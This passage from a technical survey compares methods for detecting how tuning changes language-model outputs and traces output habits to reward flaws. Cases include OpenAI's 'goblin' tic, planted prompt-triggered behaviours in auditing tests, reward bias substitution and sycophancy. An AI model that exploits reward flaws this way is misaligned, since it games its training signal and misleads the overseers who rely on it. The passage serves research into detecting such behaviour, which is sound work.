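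### Cost and reliability

Jiang and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder method with two describers. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list differences between responses to the same prompt, but one merged the differences by summarizing them and the other by clustering them. The table gives the number of tokens each method processed to generate its descriptions.

| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Describer, summarizing | Describer, clustering |
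|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a version tuned to handle images | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a notice about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The language-model describers needed roughly two to eight times as many tokens as the sparse autoencoder method. The difference was largest in comparisons among many models, because the sparse autoencoder method processes each response once and can reuse the result. Studies of tuning usually compare two models, and for those comparisons the difference was closer to a factor of two.

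The sparse autoencoder method found larger differences on average than the language-model describers. In comparisons among many models, its descriptions were also more likely to pass the judge's check. With only two versions to compare, the describers' sentences were about as likely to pass, and together they covered as many distinctive responses or slightly more. In a separate test on known differences between film genres, GPT-5 given a simple request scored 0.90 for matching the true difference, while the sparse autoencoder scored 0.75. On responses rewritten in different tones, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the sparse autoencoder scored 0.80.

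The methods tend to detect different kinds of differences, as the comparison of Vicuna with LLaVA-Next shows. The describer that summarized differences reported flawed reasoning and factual errors in LLaVA-Next's responses, while the sparse autoencoder method found stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody". One refusal ended with the seemingly unrelated fragment "nobody likes a dirty talker". A list of word ratios would probably also catch these words, because they appeared verbatim in many responses.

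Describers can be unreliable when searching a large collection of texts for a small pattern. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian writing full of emoji, among 990 others. They shuffled the collection ten times and asked a language model for unexpected correlations each time. It found the hidden texts in only some of the orders, even at temperature zero. The test looked for correlations within one collection, not differences between two models. Still, the order of the texts could affect any describer that reads them in large batches, but it doesn't affect a count.

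### "I hope it is correct"

Tülu 3 is a language model tuned from Llama 3.1. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from its training data for prompt features that tended to occur with particular response features. Mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. Reading the examples showed that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The baseline language model did not find this pattern.

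The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training data. Tülu 3 learned to use it, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same pretrained model, did not. It appeared most often in answers to multi-part problems that involved a character, and also in some answers to programming questions.

Counting n-grams would probably have caught the habit in Tülu 3's outputs. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the phrase appears in *k* of the tuned model's responses and none of the other's. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5ᵏ. If the researcher tests 100,000 phrases and this is the only real change, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is 0.05/100,000, so the phrase must appear in at least 22 responses. A set of mathematics prompts could easily produce that many, but general chat prompts might include too few suitable problems.

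The researcher would have to keep common words and count whole phrases, since the word "hope" also occurs in polite endings such as "I hope this helps".

A researcher studying the training data has no second model to compare with, but could list the most frequent five-word phrases or compare answers to mathematics problems with all other answers. Either method might reveal the phrase, but not that a problem with several parts and a character was especially likely to trigger it. Jiang and colleagues had to vary the prompts and test the model to find that out.

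### Agents that write their own prompts

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind built agents that choose their own prompts to look for behaviour that a fixed set of prompts would miss. Each agent sends prompts to two models, reads the responses and decides what to try next, for up to ten turns. It then reports a difference or says it found none. The team ran 50 agents with different starting prompts on each pair of models.

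Many of the results were specific enough to count. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often followed its code with the heading "Key improvements and explanations:" and ended every response with a blank line break. Counting phrases in responses to similar prompts could find the name and the heading, but usually not the line break.

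The agents rarely reported a difference between two identical models, which is the same kind of control as sampling a base model twice. The team also planted behaviours that only certain prompts triggered, and the agents were better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger. In one successful case, a model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words, and an agent put the limit at about 175 characters. In an unsuccessful case, spelling mistakes in the prompt made the model use British spelling, but the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?".

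The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though they could have asked about wedding clothes. They reported instead that the model wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer introduced itself as an AI in safety-critical situations. The team suspects that such side effects were more noticeable than the intended change. Freedom to choose prompts does not help if an obvious difference distracts the agent. Removing known differences, such as length, from the comparison might reduce this problem.

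### A policy trained by reinforcement learning

Few of these tests involve a policy that was trained with reinforcement learning and whose outputs were saved throughout training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game based on negotiation. Its reward came from fixed rules, mainly points for gaining territory, not from a reward model.

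Each game was about 50,000 tokens long, so a language model first summarized individual games and then batches of games. Claude Opus 4.5 read these summaries and proposed 14 ways in which the policy's play had changed. The researchers compared these proposals with features from a sparse autoencoder, taken individually or grouped by similar meaning.

They then tested whether each description helped a judge tell a 250-token extract written early in training from one written late. Only 3 of the describer's 14 descriptions (21%) led to a significant improvement, compared with 9 of 20 individual features (45%) and 26 of 29 groups (90%). Yet three experts who had worked on the training system rated the describer's sentences the most helpful. People can therefore find a description useful even when it does not help a judge recognize the change.

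The test probably put the describer at a disadvantage. Summaries of whole games draw attention to long-term strategy, and a 250-token extract may not contain enough of the game to show it. Two of the most successful feature groups described behaviors that were easier to spot in a short extract: the policy correcting itself with "Wait" and speaking as Napoleon with royal titles. Word ratios would probably reveal both.

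### Rules that a language model writes and code counts

A language model can also propose patterns for a program to count. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this approach to find superficial patterns that a text classifier might exploit. A language model reads batches of texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false. Another model checks that the code matches each pattern's description, and the first model rewrites faulty code.

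The program then runs every rule on every text. It uses Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts, to check whether texts matching a rule are more likely to have a given label. After correcting for the number of tests, it repeats the test on texts it set aside. To study tuning, a researcher could use "base" and "tuned" as the labels and replace Fisher's test with McNemar's for paired outputs. The language model would supply ideas that a fixed list lacks, and the counts would be exact and repeatable.

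Ravuru and Srivastava compared their method with single-word statistics on a classifier that detects toxic comments. Such a classifier can learn to treat any mention of certain religions or ethnic groups as a sign of toxicity. The researchers used the patterns each method found to form balanced groups of comments, then retrained the classifier's last layer on those groups. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

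| Source of the patterns | Statistical filter | Worst-group accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 58.97 ± 1.32 |
| Single-word statistics | No | 64.80 ± 6.91 |
| Single-word statistics | Yes | 68.19 ± 0.85 |
| Language model | No | 65.10 ± 4.21 |
| Language model, as rules (UNMASK) | Yes | 71.84 ± 1.94 |

The language model's patterns were hardly better than single words without a filter, but they led by 3.65 percentage points with one. Part of that lead came from an additional step, in which UNMASK edited patterns out of texts and kept only the patterns whose removal affected the classifier's predictions. Without this step, UNMASK scored 70.67%.

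The word list did worse partly because its top ten words were all insults and none named an identity. UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identities. A longer word list might have included some of those identities too.

The order reversed with another training method, which uses a simple model of the superficial patterns to keep the main classifier from relying on them. UNMASK scored 65.96% and single-word statistics 69.34%. These scores measure how useful the patterns are for retraining a classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about which method describes a difference better.

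Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and filtering steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. In the subset about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting, mostly in the rejected responses. Strong patterns also included opening like a teacher for mathematics and using markdown headers for factual questions. For safety prompts, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the filter.

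Most of the patterns were thresholds or counts, such as the number of list items, which a list of n-grams cannot express. The patterns describe the benchmark's data and do not show that any reward model relies on them. Some may also be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examines a reward model more directly. It generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses that the model had scored, tested the explanations with edited responses, and identified six possible ways to exploit the model.

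Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that rules written as code cannot capture a pattern that depends on meaning, such as agreeing with a false belief. A language-model describer can propose such a change, but a person or a judge still has to check it.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to test log-odds ratios or clusters of outputs directly against language-model describers on overoptimized policies. *Position* (2025) compares more of the methods and finds that descriptions from sparse autoencoder features predicted a target better than those from language-model prompts, topic models or n-grams. But it tests them on general text, for example to predict how many readers a headline attracts, not on a model's outputs before and after tuning.

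A direct test would need to use policies with known flaws, give every method the same responses, and limit how many findings each method could report. It should also include flaws that both the describers and the reward model might miss, since both may favour confident, well-structured answers.

The table below compares the methods as far as current evidence allows. Cells marked E are based on published results, and those marked R are inferred from how the method works.

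| What tuning changed | Word and phrase ratios | Style counts | Topic models and clusters of outputs | Describers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused words and stock phrases | Yes (E) | Only phrases on the list (R) | Rarely (R) | Sometimes (E) |
| Length of answers | No (R) | Yes (E) | Rarely (R) | Yes (E) |
| Lists, tables and headers | Only if the program keeps the formatting marks (R) | Yes (E) | Rarely (R) | Yes (E) |
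| Subjects chosen when the prompt leaves them open | Yes (E) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Probably (R) |
| Style of reasoning | Partly, through words such as "so" and "wait" (R) | Partly (R) | Poorly, because clusters follow the subject (E) | Yes (E) |
| Harmful advice in a few answers | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Yes, in one test (E) |
| Invented facts | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Unreliably (E) |
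| Behaviour that the prompts do not bring out | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (E) |

The evidence for different methods comes from different models and prompts, so two cells marked E in the same row do not show which method is more sensitive.

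## From a difference in outputs to a flaw in the reward

A count can show that a tuned model writes more lists than its base model, or uses a word more often. Concluding that the model is exploiting a flaw in the reward takes three premises:

1. The feature is more common after tuning.
2. The reward model scores responses higher when they have the feature.
3. Better quality does not explain the higher scores.

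Even if all three are true, the conclusion can be false, because something other than the reward may have made the feature more common. For instance, a model might learn to write lists from the example answers in its instruction tuning, and a reward model that also gives lists higher scores might make them only slightly more common.

### Evidence for each premise

Paired outputs and a simple test can establish the first premise, but they don't show what caused the change. Instruction tuning is one possible cause. The tuned Llama that Juzek and Ward studied had gone through instruction tuning, preparation for tool use, safety training and preference learning. They attribute the overused words to preference learning because none of the other stages is known to cause overuse, which is weaker than showing that the other stages don't cause it. The training data is another possible cause, since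 a model can pick up phrases from it, as Tülu 3 did with "I hope it is correct". A third is a difference in output length, though researchers can adjust for that.

Comparing models from just before and just after the reward-based stage helps show what that stage changed, and this is possible with Olmo 3, a family of open models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, including some saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), some after DPO and some after reinforcement learning. Several variants went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning, each with rewards for one kind of task, such as mathematics or code. If a feature becomes more common in one of these variants, supervised fine-tuning cannot be the cause.

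Testing the second premise requires scores from the reward model. Testing the third requires a separate standard, such as human votes or questions with known answers. To show that the reward caused the change, a researcher has to alter the reward and tune again.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit to a reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check ChatGPT for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

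Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference without any flaw in the reward.

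OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task is good evidence for the second premise, but it does not isolate the effect of the word. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would show how much the word contributed. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

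The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to other settings. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without the instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Later training could then reinforce the habit, because supervised fine-tuning reuses some of the models' own outputs as examples. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. The training data was probably also a cause by then, so comparing the two models' outputs could not have isolated the effect of the reward.

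OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words for them out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone, but this shows only the effect of removing the personality's instructions. Because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, if a later model didn't mention goblins, we couldn't tell which change mattered more. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

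In this case, counting confirmed a habit someone had already noticed. A ranking of all words might have found it without the researcher's hunch. Assuming equal amounts of text before and after the launch, and independent uses, a 175% rise in "goblin" gives a z-score of 5 with about 33 uses before and 92 after. "Gremlin" would need about 236 uses before and 359 after to reach the same score. But ChatGPT's traffic is not a set of paired outputs, so the ranking would also include words from topics users had started asking about, and someone would still have to notice that "goblin" was out of place.

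The case also shows why researchers need to read the texts behind a count. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend reporting both the share of responses that contain such a pattern and the share in which at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate. If "frog" appeared in 40 of 10,000 responses and was out of place in 3, the figures would be 0.4% and 0.03%. Code can calculate the first figure, but someone has to judge each use to get the second, which is the one relevant to the third premise.

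### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's rewards, so Juzek and Ward tested people instead. If raters slightly favour texts with words such as "underscore", tuning on their choices could make those words more common.

Juzek and Ward took 50 medical abstracts from 2020, had GPT-4o reduce each to keywords, and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words and dropped any with well-known "AI words" such as "realm", which readers might recognize. They scored each of the remaining 8,710 abstracts by adding up its words' percentage increases from Llama Base to Llama Instruct and dividing by 1,000. They then formed 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring abstract of similar length from the same keywords. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. A single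 use of "nuanced" adds 8.3, so one word could account for most of the difference within a pair.

Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English is an official or widely used language. They asked each participant to rate 20 of the pairs. Of the 4,039 ratings kept for analysis, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the flagged words and 47.6% favoured the other (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

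The effect is small, but tuning can amplify a small preference. Under the formula that links reward scores to preferences, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the odds of one response over another by

exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β).

With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.10 means that tuning multiplies the odds of the favoured abstract over the other by about 2.6. With β = 0.02, the factor is about 120. These factors hold if the reward model learned the preference exactly and tuning reached the optimum, so they show only that a small preference could be enough.

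It is less certain that the raters had a preference at all. The chi-square test treats the ratings as independent, but they came from 213 people who judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 52.4%, with a reported z-score of 33.2, but that z-score measures the distance from 0% rather than from the 50% expected by chance. These figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant.

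In the pairs with "nuanced", raters chose the abstract with more flagged words 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put readers off, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards and say that it needs more data.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, 18 answered too quickly and 11 completed too few items. They cite similar rates in other online studies. Excluding careless participants reduces noise, but it may also make the sample less like the paid raters that the experiment was meant to imitate. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim may rely more on impressive words, but such raters may instead choose almost at random. The effect among working raters could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured.

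Also, a reward model trained on the raters' choices might ignore a preference this weak or exaggerate it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an example of exaggeration. In open preference datasets, people chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, but reward models trained on these choices linked length to reward much more strongly.

### Correlating scores with features

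A researcher with access to the reward model can test it directly. The simplest method uses pairs of existing responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the researcher computes the difference in a feature, such as the number of bullet points, and the difference in reward. The correlation between these differences across all pairs shows whether responses with more of the feature tend to score higher. Rules like those UNMASK generates could supply features to test.

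Pooling responses to different prompts can give a misleading correlation between length and reward. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four more advanced reward models tended to score longer responses lower after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. The within-prompt correlation matters more for tuning, because the policy chooses among possible responses to the same prompt.

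Researchers can also test directly whether a reward model favors individual words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as complete answers to prompts about the best, greatest or worst thing. Words with positive sentiment tended to score higher when the prompt asked for the best or greatest thing, and lower when it asked for the worst. However, a word that scores well on its own may not raise the score of a paragraph.

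Correlation cannot separate the effects of features that occur together. Answers with lists are often longer and more thorough too, so a reward model that responds only to thoroughness would still seem to favour lists.

### Editing one feature at a time

An edit test changes one feature, leaves the rest of the response alone and compares the scores. Code can make some edits exactly, such as deleting "Certainly!" from the start of an answer. For others, such as changes to jargon, a language model has to rewrite the text and may also polish it in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore exaggerated a feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and used the reward model to compare the two rewritten versions. Any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

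Three people also judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. The correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. This tests the second and third premises together by showing that the reward model favours the features and that people mostly do not, with lists as the main exception.

Some of these preferences may have come from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a training pair had a structured format, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, where little else differed, people's preference for structure was stronger than in the training data and their preference for jargon was weaker. Jargon may have done well in the training data partly because it appeared in answers that were better for other reasons.

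Testing reward models on questions with known answers avoids the need for human votes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with one incorrect answer and two correct ones, a concise version that averaged 171 words and a verbose version that averaged 477. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose, but several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had trained them to avoid favouring long answers. If answers become longer after tuning with one of these newer models, the reward model's preference for length is probably not the cause.

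Fein and colleagues also added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers to other questions. This lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A policy tuned with such a reward might learn to stop hedging, which would appear in a word list as a fall in the frequency of "I think" and "not sure".

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, extends edit tests to combinations of styles. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on every combination. It scored the correct answer higher 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% (worse than guessing) when the incorrect answer had the richer style.

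The third premise is still the hardest to settle, because people's ratings also vary with style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of extra length and by 1.93 points for each standard deviation of extra lists and headings. These figures control for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. They are correlations, so the longer responses may also have been more useful. But if people do like length and lists, a reward model that favours them partly matches their preferences.

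### Correcting one feature can shift the problem to another

Once a test has identified a bias, removing it from the reward can lead the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. When they penalized length, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that tracked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

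The problem arises because features are correlated. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. Many reward models already score confident answers higher, so leaving out "I'm not entirely sure" raises the score in two ways, whether or not the answer is right.

Agreement with the user may be similarly linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined eight models' responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. In the tuning experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

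Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out substitution. Developers measure a correction on existing responses, but tuning then leads the policy to write new ones, in which the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a mathematical example in which only the starting policy varies. The reward model, the correction and the test responses stay the same, so the test scores are identical. Depending on the starting policy, the correction works, works but also changes an unrelated feature, causes harmful substitution, or goes too far.

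They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to tune a policy, or to pick the best of several responses, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. They also recommend repeating this with at least two starting models. Style counts suit part of this task because a researcher can recompute dozens of them, including counts of hedging phrases, after every correction, though measuring sycophancy usually requires a judge.

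A correction can also reverse the original bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applied a length correction to a reward model and tested it on RM-Bench. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| | Correct answer has the richer style | Incorrect answer has the richer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
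| After the correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The reward model went from favouring the richer style to favouring the plainer one, and its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

Edited responses can also be used as training data to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues and *RewardExplainer* both had a language model add a bias to the rejected response in a pair, left the preferred response unchanged, and trained the reward model on the new pairs. The rate at which Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models disagreed with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models' original preference had already matched people's.

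### Timing the change

Counting a feature at every checkpoint shows when it starts becoming more common, and the researcher can then compare that point with changes in the reward and in quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the models behind its social chat characters. The team counts features such as length, emoji and the phrase "I feel like" in preferred and rejected responses, which can reveal a risk before tuning starts. It also counts them in outputs after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, which shows at which stage a feature changed.

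Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 of the 15 model versions that Meta built. On prompts from users, a reward model preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On internal prompts, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model. They changed the instructions for raters and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions.

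But version 11 also had a spike in emoji, and it raised the same measure of use by 18.2%. So the emoji count alone could not have distinguished the successful version from the failed one. The live test and the gap between the two reward-model figures were more informative, although how much people use a chatbot is an imperfect measure of quality.

Sometimes the available checkpoints do not show the habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin contrast similar to "not X but Y" in 12 open checkpoints from five model families. Ten of them used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in commercial models offered through online services. The open checkpoints therefore cannot show which training stage made the contrast so common in the commercial models.

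When checkpoints show a rise during reinforcement learning, a researcher can identify the stage responsible but not the reward, since many training runs combine several rewards. To separate their effects, the researcher needs to score outputs for the same task with each reward, as OpenAI did for the goblins, or repeat the run with one reward removed.
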